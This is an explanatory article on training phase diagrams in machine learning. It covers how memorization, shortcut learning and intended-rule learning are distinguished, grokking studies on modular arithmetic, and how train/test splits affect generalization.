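# Training phase diagrams and whether a model learns the intended rule or a shortcut

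## How phase diagrams separate memorization, shortcuts and intended rules

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function fits a set of examples. The network can fit them by memorizing each one, by using a shortcut (a simple pattern that happens to go along with the right answers), or by learning the rule its designer intended. The outcome depends partly on the training settings, such as the number of examples and the size of each adjustment. A phase diagram of training maps these outcomes over two or more settings, with a separate region for each qualitatively different result.

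Phase diagrams come from physics, where they show the temperatures and pressures at which a substance is solid, liquid or gaseous. Thériault (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, argues that changing a network or its training data can similarly switch the network from one way of representing data to another, much as heat turns a liquid into a gas. Researchers hope such diagrams can show where memorization stops, where reliance on a shortcut begins and where the intended rule takes over. Whether they can depends first on what researchers measure in each training run.

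### One task, three ways to fit it

Suppose that each input is a string of 20 bits. The correct label is 1 if the first two bits differ and 0 if they match, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. The third bit is a cue that equals the label in every training example. The remaining 17 bits are random and unrelated to the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a task of this form, except that its cue disagrees with the label on a small share of examples. The cue is the simpler pattern because the third bit is enough to predict the label, while either of the first two bits alone predicts it no better than chance.

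A designer trains a network on 1,000 such strings, and it reaches 100% training accuracy, meaning it gets every training example right. It may have memorized the examples, fitting each one individually like a lookup table. It may have learned a shortcut, such as copying the third bit, which fits the training data well but gives wrong answers where it departs from the intended rule. Or it may have learned the intended rule, XOR. Training accuracy is the same in all three cases.

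Held-out accuracy is accuracy on unseen examples from the same source. This source can produce 524,288 different strings, so few of the new ones will be among the 1,000 in the lookup table. A memorizer has to guess on the rest, and it is right half the time because the two labels are equally common. Copying the third bit still works perfectly, because that bit still equals the label. A disambiguating test can catch the shortcut because it uses inputs on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. In this task, the designer can build one by generating new strings and flipping the third bit of each.

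| What the network has learned | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on the disambiguating test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Shortcut | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Intended rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These results are idealized. A network that labels a new string by copying the label of the most similar training example is essentially a memorizer, yet it will score above 50% on held-out strings and below 50% on the disambiguating test, because the cue is one of the bits that determine similarity. The shortcut's score of zero also depends on the test's design. If the third bit were set by a coin flip instead of being the reverse of the label, a network that copies it would score 50%, the same as the memorizer, and only held-out accuracy would distinguish them.

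Cues in natural data are seldom perfect. If the cue is wrong on one example in ten, a network that copies it gets those examples wrong, and its held-out accuracy is 90%, compared with 100% for a network that learns XOR. Held-out accuracy then gives a faint sign of the shortcut, but the sign fades as the exceptions become rarer, and on a hard task nobody knows what accuracy to expect from the intended rule. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, report a case in which networks classify photographs of faces by whether the hair is blond. The data contain very few blond men, so networks typically use the person's sex as a cue. Standard training gave 92.4% accuracy on held-out photographs and 50.5% on the group where the network did worst.

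A phase diagram that records only training and held-out accuracy has no region for shortcuts, so a network that has learned a perfect cue counts as one that has generalized. Some well-known maps have this limitation. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022), a study of generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data, sorted runs by when, if ever, training and held-out accuracy passed 90%. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) still uses those two accuracies, with a threshold of 95%. On either map, a network that copied a perfect cue would pass both thresholds almost together and land in the region named "comprehension". This matters little for the arithmetic tasks the researchers mapped, since nobody planted a cue in them, but it would matter if someone used the same criteria on data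 with a cue.

Li and colleagues drew a map using a second kind of test, on data where a shortcut cue fails. Their synthetic inputs had 1,024 features, and there were only 32 training examples. One feature carried the real signal, another was a cue that usually agreed with the label, and the rest were noise. They varied the strength of the cue along one axis and the amount of noise along the other. At each point they compared logistic regression, which fits a boundary between the two classes, with linear discriminant analysis, which models the distribution of inputs in each class. In one region logistic regression did better on data like the training data but worse where the cue failed, because it relied heavily on the cue. Held-out accuracy alone would have made it look like the better method there. However, the map only shows which of the two methods did better, and the better method may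 still not have learned the intended rule.

### Shortcut learning and what "intended" adds

The term shortcut learning comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which brought together failures that other researchers had described under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. In its taxonomy, some possible rules fit the training data, some of those also work on held-out data, and some of those keep working on data of a different kind.

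In one example, a plain three-layer network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by their position.

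Besides using position, a network could also have told the moons from the stars by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Moving the objects around exposes a network that uses position, but detecting one that counts pixels requires varying the objects' size. A perfect score on a disambiguating test therefore rules out only the shortcuts that the test breaks, and someone has to think of each of those shortcuts before designing the test.

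The training images don't determine whether shape or position is the right rule. Geirhos and colleagues write that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and that a network cannot infer the difference from the training data. Anyone can recognize memorization by comparing training accuracy with held-out accuracy, but distinguishing a shortcut from the intended rule requires knowing what the designer wants. In the 20-bit task, if the designer wanted the network to read the third bit, XOR would be the mistake, even with the same training data and the same network. Designers build their intention into the measurement through the labels they choose for the disambiguating test.

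The same article describes a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more of it than others. This was a sound way to predict labels from those hospitals, but it was a shortcut because the designers wanted a detector that would work elsewhere. The same problem arises when reinforcement learning agents learn a proxy for the intended goal.

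### Phases, parameters and transitions

The axes of water's phase diagram are temperature and pressure. Each is a control parameter, a quantity that an experimenter can set and vary along an axis. Telling the phases apart also requires an order parameter, a quantity whose value differs from phase to phase. Density works for liquid water and vapour, because it falls by a factor of about 1,600 when water boils at 100 °C at ordinary pressure. In training, the control parameters are settings such as the number of examples, and an accuracy can serve as the order parameter. The choice between the three accuracies matters because two phases with the same value of the order parameter appear as one on the diagram.

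In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the preferred state jumps to another as a control parameter crosses a critical value. A continuous transition also begins at a definite point, but the order parameter moves away from its old value without a jump. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains the difference with a magnet. With no outside magnetic field, the magnetization is zero above a critical temperature and grows steadily from zero as the magnet cools below it. This is a continuous transition. Reversing a weak field applied to the cold magnet flips the magnetization from one direction to the other, which is a first-order transition. Water also has a continuous transition, at 374 °C and high pressure, where the densities of liquid and vapour become equal and the boundary between them ends.

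Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, describe the mechanism in a form that carries over to networks. Let Φ be the order parameter and d the size of the system, such as the number of particles. The probability of finding the system at a given Φ is roughly proportional to

exp(−d · S(Φ)),

where S is a smooth function that does not grow with d. The system is most likely to be where S is lowest. At a first-order transition S has two separate valleys, and a change in the control parameter lowers one of them past the other. The preferred value of Φ then switches from one valley floor to the other, with nothing in between. At a continuous transition the valley in which the system already sits shifts or splits, and Φ moves along with it.

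The same formula shows why a perfectly sharp transition needs an infinitely large system. Suppose two valleys of equal width differ in depth by 0.01. With d = 100, the odds in favour of the deeper one are only about 2.7 to 1, so the system is in the shallower one 27% of the time. With d = 10,000, the odds are e¹⁰⁰ to 1, so the system is practically never in the shallower one. As the control parameter passes its critical value, a small system therefore moves gradually from one average to the other, while a large one moves almost at once. Kadanoff argues more generally that the quantities describing a finite system come from a finite sum of exponentials, which is always smooth. In a magnet with few atoms, for example, the magnetization passes smoothly through zero when the field reverses. The change gets steeper with more atoms but becomes a jump only in an infinite system.

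Real networks are finite, so a jump calculated for an infinite network should appear in experiments as a steep but smooth change. Near the boundary, runs that differ only in their random starting point should also end in different phases.

However, a sharp line on a measured phase diagram does not prove a first-order transition. When researchers colour each cell by whether accuracy has passed 95%, a slow rise from 90% to 99% also produces a sharp border. To distinguish the two cases, they have to plot the order parameter itself across the border for several network sizes and check whether the step steepens as the networks get larger. The formula also assumes the system has had time to settle. Very clean water can stay liquid above 100 °C, and a network can likewise stay for a long time in a solution that is no longer preferred. The measured border may then depend on where training started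 and when it stopped.

### The vocabulary of training

Training needs a score for how wrong the network is on its examples, and this score is the loss. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, in which direction a small change would lower the loss, and moves the weight that way. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the move:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight).

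Training is very slow when the learning rate is very small, and when it is very large the weights overshoot and may never settle. The learning rate can also affect which solution the network finds. Geirhos and colleagues, summarizing earlier experiments, report that large learning rates favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small ones favour complex patterns and memorization. Since the simple shared pattern may be the shortcut, a setting that moves a network away from memorization does not necessarily move it towards the intended rule.

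Weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction η × γ of its value at every step, in addition to the update just described, where γ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, a weight with no influence on the loss halves about every 6,900 steps. Weights stay large only if they keep the loss down, so weight decay favours solutions that fit the data with small weights. It is a common form of regularization, which means any measure that helps keep a network from fitting its training data too closely.

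Initialization is the choice of weights before training begins. These starting weights are usually random, so two runs with identical settings can end differently. Their overall size can also serve as a control parameter. In one run by LaBonte and Muthukumar, the network had 10 neurons, each neuron's incoming weights formed a vector of length 0.01, and the learning rate was 0.05.

Many of the phase diagrams that theorists calculate, rather than measure, use a teacher-student model. The theorist fixes one network, the teacher, uses it to label random inputs, and trains a second network, the student, on those labels. The teacher's weights are the rule to be learned. The theorist knows them exactly, so there is a direct order parameter, the overlap, which measures how closely the student's weights point in the same direction as the teacher's. Theorists can often calculate the overlap in the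 limit where the number of input dimensions and the number of examples grow to infinity together, and the transitions are sharp in that limit.

*Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) presents a phase diagram whose axes are the number of examples per weight and the inverse of the regularization strength. The diagram has a memorization phase and a "specialization" phase, in which units of the student network align with units of the teacher network. When data are scarce, strong regularization works best because it keeps the student from memorizing. When data are plentiful, a suitable regularization strength lets the student align with the teacher.

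This map also lacks a shortcut region, in this case because the inputs contain no cue. If the theorist adds one, the calculation can track the student's overlap with the teacher's weights and its overlap with the cue. These two values distinguish a student that relies on the shortcut from one that has learned the intended rule.

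## The 2022 phase diagram of grokking on small arithmetic tasks

Liu and colleagues drew their four-phase map to try to explain a result from earlier the same year. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. One table was for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do on a clock. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the networks on a random half of the entries and held out the rest.

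The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. Its held-out accuracy improved very little until about 100,000 steps and came close to 100% only after almost a million. Anyone who had stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network had memorized its data. Power and colleagues named this late generalization grokking.

The delay before generalization was longer with less training data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together. Weight decay helped more than any other intervention tested, and more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. The learning rate had to fall within a range spanning about a factor of ten.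 No network generalized on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the step limit, even when trained on 95% of the table.

### Why the arrangement of the numbers matters

Liu and colleagues replaced the transformer with a model simple enough to analyse. It gives each number i a trainable vector Eᵢ, called its embedding. To answer i + j, the model adds the two embeddings and passes the total to a decoder, a small network that turns it into an answer:

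answer = Dec(Eᵢ + Eⱼ).

The main task was adding two numbers from 0 to 9, without modular wrapping. There are 55 examples if i + j and j + i count as the same one.

The decoder receives only the total of the two embeddings, so it has to give the same output for any two pairs with the same total. Suppose each embedding is a single number, Eᵢ = 0.3i − 1. Then E₆ + E₈ = 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2, and E₅ + E₉ = 0.5 + 1.7 = 2.2. If 6 + 8 is in the training set, the decoder learns to output 14 when it receives 2.2, and it will then get 5 + 9 right without having trained on it. If E₉ were −0.4 instead, 5 + 9 would give a total of 0.1, and training on 6 + 8 would not teach the decoder to output 14 for that total.

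If embeddings are points in a plane and E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the four points are the corners of a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues defined a representation quality index (RQI) as the share of all possible parallelograms that the embeddings actually form, within a small tolerance. The numbers 0 to 3 have three possible parallelograms, from 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. Evenly spaced embeddings form all three and have an RQI of 1, while random embeddings almost always have an RQI of 0.

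The RQI is an order parameter computed from the network's embeddings. Liu and colleagues show two addition models with 100% training accuracy. One had an RQI of 0 and a held-out accuracy of 10%, and the other had an RQI of 0.6 and a held-out accuracy of 90%. The index works less well when embeddings have many dimensions, because the embedded numbers may be evenly spaced along one dimension and scattered along the rest. If the decoder ignores the scattered dimensions, the model generalizes despite an RQI near zero.

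### How much data fixes the arrangement

If 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 are both in the training set, the decoder has to give the same answer to both. Liu and colleagues considered an ideal decoder that never gives one answer to two different totals. With such a decoder, fitting the training data forces E₅ + E₉ to equal E₆ + E₈. Real decoders are less strict, but the researchers assumed that training still pulls the two totals together. They described this pull with an "effective loss":

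ℓ = (average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|²) / (sum of |Eₖ|² over all numbers k).

The average is over pairs of training examples with i + j = m + n. Dividing by the overall size of the embeddings keeps the loss from falling merely because all of them shrink. The formula does not include the decoder.

Each parallelogram implied by the training set is one linear equation in the embeddings, and the effective loss is zero when all these equations hold. Shifting all the embeddings by the same amount or stretching them all by the same factor always keeps the equations true. If no other changes do, the embeddings must be evenly spaced along a line. Otherwise, the embeddings of some numbers can move out of place without raising the loss.

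The equations also combine, so the data can fix parallelograms that no pair of training examples shows directly. Take the numbers 0 to 5. Training on 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 gives E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃, and training on 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 gives E₁ + E₅ = E₂ + E₄. Adding the two equations and cancelling leaves E₀ + E₅ = E₂ + E₃, although no training example so far adds up to 5. Two more equations, from 0 + 2 = 1 + 1 and 2 + 4 = 3 + 3, remove every freedom except shifting and stretching. Seven well-chosen examples out of a possible 21 are therefore enough. (Liu and colleagues count eight, because they list 2 + 4 twice.)

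Random training sets are less efficient. For the numbers 0 to 9, the probability that a random set leaves only the two harmless freedoms rises steeply at a training fraction of about 0.4, or 22 of the 55 examples. In trained networks, the number of steps needed to reach an RQI of 0.95 changed sharply at the same fraction. The threshold depends on the task, and the measured value for a table of permutations of three objects was about 0.5. The boundary is also blurred, as expected in such a small system, because one random set of 22 examples may fix the arrangement while another does not.

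Evenly spaced embeddings are not quite enough for perfect accuracy, because the training set must also include each answer at least once. For example, 0 + 0 is the only pair that adds up to 0. If it is held out, the decoder cannot learn which label to give, however the embeddings are arranged, because the labels are arbitrary vectors or categories.

The same equations predict how long generalization takes. Near the evenly spaced arrangement, each kind of departure from it shrinks exponentially, at a rate λ that depends on the training set. Sorted from the smallest, λ₁ and λ₂ are zero and correspond to shifting and stretching. The slowest real correction has rate λ₃, so the number of steps is proportional to

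1 / (λ₃ × η),

where η is the learning rate of the embeddings. With η = 0.001 and λ₃ = 0.2, the slowest departure shrinks by a factor of 2.7 every 5,000 steps. With λ₃ = 0.1 it takes 10,000. Below the critical fraction λ₃ is usually zero, so the arrangement never becomes even. Above it λ₃ grows on average as data are added, which accounts for the pattern that Power and colleagues had found. Real networks followed the predicted trend but not the exact times, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference between the effective loss and the actual one is to blame.

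### Four phases and where they lie

For the phase diagrams of addition, Liu and colleagues fixed the data and varied the training settings. They trained on 45 of the 55 examples, about twice the critical fraction, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure to generalize. They sorted each run by three criteria.

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Held-out accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
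|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Confusion | No | No | Not applicable |

The held-out set had only ten examples, so accuracy moved in steps of ten percentage points, and a run counted as comprehension or grokking only if the model got all ten right.

One sweep varied the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder separately, each between 0.00001 and 0.01. A fast decoder with slow embeddings led to memorization. Such a decoder can fit an answer to each total, wherever it lies, before the embeddings are ordered. A very slow decoder with fast embeddings generalized late because the decoder took so long to train. Comprehension required the embeddings to learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

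The other main sweep varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay while keeping the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001. When the decoder's learning rate was high, models memorized with little weight decay but ended in confusion with strong weight decay, unable to fit even the training data. Grokking occurred in a band between comprehension and memorization, for addition with either of two loss functions and for the permutation table. Because of this position, Liu and colleagues interpreted grokking as a result of badly tuned settings. In further sweeps, larger batches (more examples per update) and smaller starting embeddings favoured comprehension, while weight decay on the embeddings made little difference.

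The borders on these maps depend on the cut-offs. A delay of 990 steps counts as comprehension and one of 1,010 as grokking, though the networks may not otherwise differ. The step limit matters more. The division run in which Power and colleagues discovered grokking had barely begun to generalize at 100,000 steps, so it would count as memorization under these criteria. Other researchers use the same names differently. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), which calculates boundaries in learning rate and weight decay, counts a run as grokking if both accuracies end above 90%, however short the delay. It also adds a "forgetting" phase for runs that fit the training data and then lose the fit.

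A border drawn with a step limit may therefore mark only where generalization becomes too slow to observe, or it could mark a real change, beyond which memorization is stable and the network would never generalize, however long it trained. Kataria (2026) trained 384 configurations of a small network on modular arithmetic and argues in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* that the change is real. Nearly all configurations with a weight decay of 1 or more grokked, whatever the learning rate, compared with fewer than 60% of those with a weight decay of 0.1. The share rose from below 60% to above 95% within a threefold increase in weight decay. Kataria conjectures that stronger decay makes the memorizing solution unstable.

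However, Kataria's own formula for the time to generalize leaves room for the other reading. Among the runs that grokked, the time was roughly proportional to

(data fraction)^−2.04 × (learning rate)^−0.50 × (weight decay)^−0.64,

with a further, weaker dependence on the network's width. Cutting weight decay tenfold therefore makes generalization about 4.4 times slower, and some of the runs that failed may simply have run out of steps. The formula explains 73% of the variation in times. It also differs from the toy theory, in which the time falls in proportion to the learning rate and not to its square root, although the networks are too different for this to count as a refutation.

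The effective theory cannot determine where these borders lie, because it does not model the decoder and so cannot account for the decoder's learning rate or weight decay. The only boundary it calculates is the critical amount of training data, and the amount of data does not always determine whether a model groks. Tian and colleagues stopped grokking in addition modulo 97, without changing the size of the training set, by always keeping a + b and b + a on the same side of the train-test split.

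### From the toy model to a transformer and to images

Liu and colleagues repeated the second sweep on a transformer that learned addition modulo 53, with 256-dimensional embeddings. In one run, the transformer had 100% training accuracy and 10% held-out accuracy after 1,000 steps, and 100% on both after 20,000. The embeddings showed no visible structure early in training, but by step 20,000 they formed a circle when projected onto their two main directions.

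The transformer's map had the same four phases. Weight decay had brought no clear benefit in the toy model, but a moderate amount made the transformer generalize much faster, and with suitable settings the delay disappeared. The researchers conjecture that a network with so many spare dimensions needs the extra pressure towards a simple decoder. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had a similar effect. At a high enough dropout rate, the transformer generalized in under 1,000 steps without grokking.

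Their last map was for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Networks do not normally grok on MNIST, so the researchers induced it by cutting the training set from 50,000 images to 1,000 and enlarging the starting weights, ninefold in the run they show. They also lowered the held-out accuracy threshold from 90% to 60%. All four phases appeared again, with confusion where both the last layer's learning rate and the weight decay were high. But memorization occurred where both were low, whereas in the toy model it occurred when the decoder learned fast.

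Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023), in *[Re] "Towards Understanding Grokking"*, tried to reproduce these phase diagrams with their own code. They needed help from the original researchers because the original paper omitted some settings, including the type of neuron in the toy model and the batch size for MNIST. Their diagrams for the toy model matched the published ones. On MNIST, they tested a wider range of settings and found another memorization region. They argue that the original memorization region was grokking with an even longer delay.

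This is plausible because weak weight decay acts slowly. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.00001, the lowest value on the MNIST map, 100,000 steps of decay shrink a weight that nothing else changes by only 0.1%. If generalization on MNIST depends on shrinking the enlarged starting weights, a run in that corner of the map ends before weight decay has made much progress.

Researchers have not settled how much generalization depends on weight decay. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) found that networks without regularization never generalized in their runs. Yet the original division run generalized without weight decay, though it lasted up to a million steps and may have benefited from the noise of small random batches. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) describe several competing explanations of the delay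 and some conflicting findings, including a report of grokking under a penalty that pushed the weights to grow.

### The rule inside the network

Accuracy shows that a network has generalized but not how it computes its answers. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113 after training on 30% of the addition table. The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. For example, on a 12-hour clock face, 8 is a turn of 240° and 6 is a turn of 180°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, so the hand points to 2, which is 8 + 6 modulo 12.

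The transformer does this at several speeds at once. For a frequency k, it represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113. Its middle layers combine the values for a and b, using the standard trigonometric identities, into the sine and cosine for a + b. Its last layer then gives each candidate answer c a score made up of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Each term is largest when c is the correct answer. One frequency alone would separate the candidates poorly. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998, against 1 for the correct one, but with k = 35 it gets −0.99. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose terms add up at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

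The researchers tested this account by deleting parts of the computation. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95%, presumably because those parts were left over from memorization. This is much stronger evidence about the learned rule than held-out accuracy, but it took a great deal of manual work, even on a tiny network.

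Nanda and colleagues also showed what happens during the delay. The network memorized its training data in the first 1,400 passes through it. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually built the rotation algorithm while held-out accuracy stayed low. Held-out accuracy jumped only after that, as weight decay removed the memorized answers. On a phase diagram based on accuracy, the network would have been classified as memorizing throughout those 8,000 passes. The researchers could follow the change with measurements based on the five frequencies, but they chose these after seeing the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

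The parallelogram theory also doesn't fully account for the rotation algorithm. If the embeddings of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lie on a circle, E₅ + E₉ and E₆ + E₈ point in the same direction but have different lengths, so the four embeddings don't form an exact parallelogram. A decoder that reads only the direction still gives the same answer for both sums. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest measuring distance by what the decoder can distinguish.

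Networks that generalize on this task do not all work in the same way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that some use a procedure called Pizza instead of the Clock procedure just described, and that networks switch sharply between the two as their width and the strength of their attention (the mechanism that moves information between input positions) vary. Both procedures fall in the same region on a map of held-out accuracy. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two are versions of a single, more abstract method related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

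Neither procedure is a shortcut. The table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries, and Nanda and colleagues tested the network on every entry they had not used for training. A network that gets all of them right is right on every possible input, so there is no input on which a shortcut could give a different answer from the intended rule.

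## How the train/test split of modular addition decides whether a model generalizes

Networks do not generalize on modular addition if they train on too little of the addition table. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, this is because a small training set does not fix the position of every embedding. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed instead that with little data, memorizing requires smaller weights than applying the rule. Later experiments varied which examples were in the training set but not how many, and showed that the choice of examples can matter as much as the number.

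### The cost of memorizing

A circuit, in this account, is any mechanism inside the network that turns an input into a score for each possible answer. Varma and colleagues suppose that a network learning addition can contain a memorizing circuit and a circuit that applies the rule. Training minimizes

classification loss + (α / 2) × P²,

where P is the overall size of the weights and α is the strength of weight decay. The classification loss keeps falling as the scores of the correct answers grow, even after every answer is right, so it pushes the weights up while weight decay pushes them down. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally high scores with smaller weights, and training gradually shifts weight towards the more efficient circuit. Grokking occurs when the memorizing circuit is quicker to learn but less efficient.

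The amount of training data affects the competition between memorizing and learning the rule. A network that fits 1,001 examples also fits the first 1,000, so adding an example can't reduce the minimum weight norm needed to fit the data. A circuit that implements the rule already gets the new example right at its current norm, but a memorizing circuit needs a larger norm to store the new answer. Memorizing therefore takes a smaller norm than the rule for very small training sets and a larger one for large sets, and the two norms are equal at a critical dataset size. Stronger weight decay should speed up the change from one circuit to the other without moving the critical size, because it penalizes both circuits.

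Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained networks on random labels to produce ones that only memorized. To get networks that had learned the rule, they used large training sets and kept the networks whose scores came almost entirely from the trigonometric terms that Nanda and colleagues had found. The memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach a given score when they had more examples to store. For the networks that had learned the rule, the size of the weights needed did not depend on the size of the training set.

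They also predicted that a network could lose the rule. They trained networks on the full table, then continued training them on only a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the rest of the table collapsed from 100% to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. This threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. This result supports the suspicion that some of Kataria's runs with weak decay failed to generalize only because they ran out of steps.

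Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six ended with middling test accuracy (83% in one case), a result they call semi-grokking. This is weaker evidence, because the theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it, and they guess that many of these runs would have generalized fully with more training.

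The critical size also depends on the weights a network starts with. Networks that started with the rule still had about 70% test accuracy after further training on 800 to 1,000 examples, but one that started from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept". They consider the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, since networks can grok without weight decay, and speculate that gradient descent similarly favors efficient circuits.

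A more recent theorem supports part of the efficiency argument. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the networks with the smallest weights that still fit the training examples by a fixed margin. They proved that if the training set is any fixed share of the modular addition table, the accuracy of even the worst such network approaches 100% as the modulus grows. Training may not find these networks, however, and the theorem assumes that the training examples are a random sample of the table.

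### A split that keeps a + b and b + a together

A random split of the addition table often puts a + b in the training set and b + a in the held-out set. Tian and colleagues used a partly random split that kept both orders on the same side, with 4,705 of the 9,409 entries for addition modulo 97 on one side and 4,704 on the other. They used the same model, optimizer and number of training examples as in a run that had grokked with a random split. In ten runs with different seeds and splits, held-out accuracy stayed low through all 150,000 passes over the data.

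The two training sets are the same size but contain different amounts of information. If a + b and b + a count as one pair, the table has 4,753 pairs. With a random half of the table, the chance that both orders of a pair land in the held-out set is about ½ × ½ = ¼, so the training set covers about 75% of the pairs, or 3,540. With the symmetric split, the training set covers only 50%, or about 2,380, and nearly half of its examples repeat other examples with the two numbers swapped.

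Tian and colleagues also made splits in which only a share s of the pairs had both orders on the same side. The training set covers half of those pairs and all the remaining ones, so the coverage is

s/2 + (1 − s) = 1 − s/2.

With s = 0.7, it is 65%. The researchers compared these splits with random splits of different sizes.

| Split of the table modulo 97 | Training examples | Pairs covered | Clear grokking |
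|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 40% for training | about 3,760 | 64% | No |
| Random, 45% for training | about 4,230 | 70% | Yes |
| Half for training, all pairs kept together | about 4,700 | 50% | No |
| Half for training, 70% of pairs kept together | about 4,700 | 65% | No |
| Half for training, 60% of pairs kept together | about 4,700 | 68% | Yes |

Grokking returned as the share of pairs kept together fell from 70% to 60%. Coverage separates the successes from the failures, with a border somewhere between 65% and 68%. They can't be separated by the number of examples, since 4,230 were enough in one case and 4,700 were too few in another.

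### Too few distinct pairs, or too much symmetry?

These results rule out a critical size measured in raw examples. They do not show whether the symmetric training set had too few distinct unordered pairs or whether its symmetry prevented generalization. Enlarging the training set while keeping the split symmetric would distinguish these explanations. A symmetric split with 75% of the table for training covers as many unordered pairs as a random half, so networks should generalize on it if the problem was too few pairs. Tian and colleagues do not report this control.

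Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, training a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 61 with a different optimizer. In a single run on a symmetric 33% of the table, which contains 622 distinct pairs, the network did not generalize within 15,000 updates. When they enlarged the symmetric training set to 55% of the table, or about 1,040 distinct pairs, all ten networks reached at least 98.9% held-out accuracy. Networks also generalized from a random 33% of the table, which contains about as many distinct pairs as the symmetric 55%. With these two training sets, accuracy on pairs with neither order in the training set began to rise after about the same number of updates, but it took longer to reach 90% with the symmetric set.

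An earlier experiment supports this. In *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, Salah and Yevick (2024) took the table for addition modulo 53 and kept only one of a + b and b + a for each pair of different numbers. A small network trained on half of the remaining entries reached at most 85% test accuracy, but it generalized when they raised the training share to 80%.

Symmetry alone can still prevent some learning methods from generalizing. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) studied recursive feature machines, which, like neural networks, learn which features of the input matter. Machines trained on 98% of the table modulo 61, everything except doubles such as 5 + 5, got every double wrong. Moving one random example from the training set to the test set raised test accuracy to 98% in one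 version of the method, but moving both orders of a pair did not help. However, the transformers of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan generalized from fully symmetric training sets, so a lack of distinct pairs better explains the results from the transformers of Tian and colleagues.

Even so, modular addition does not always require 65% coverage. One network that Varma and colleagues trained modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy from 1,532 random examples, which cover about 1,440 distinct pairs, or 22% of the total. That is far fewer than the 2,380 pairs in the symmetric set modulo 97. But that network trained with weight decay for about 18 million passes before it generalized fully, whereas Tian and colleagues used no weight decay and stopped after 150,000. Their symmetric set may be enough for a network to learn the rule with longer training or a different training method.

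### Held-out accuracy and mirrored pairs

If a network can store one answer for both orders of a pair, the symmetric split makes memorizing more efficient, because the network has about 2,380 answers to store instead of 3,540. The efficiency argument therefore also implies that the network is more likely to memorize. Varma and colleagues mention this kind of memorization in a footnote but do not analyse it separately.

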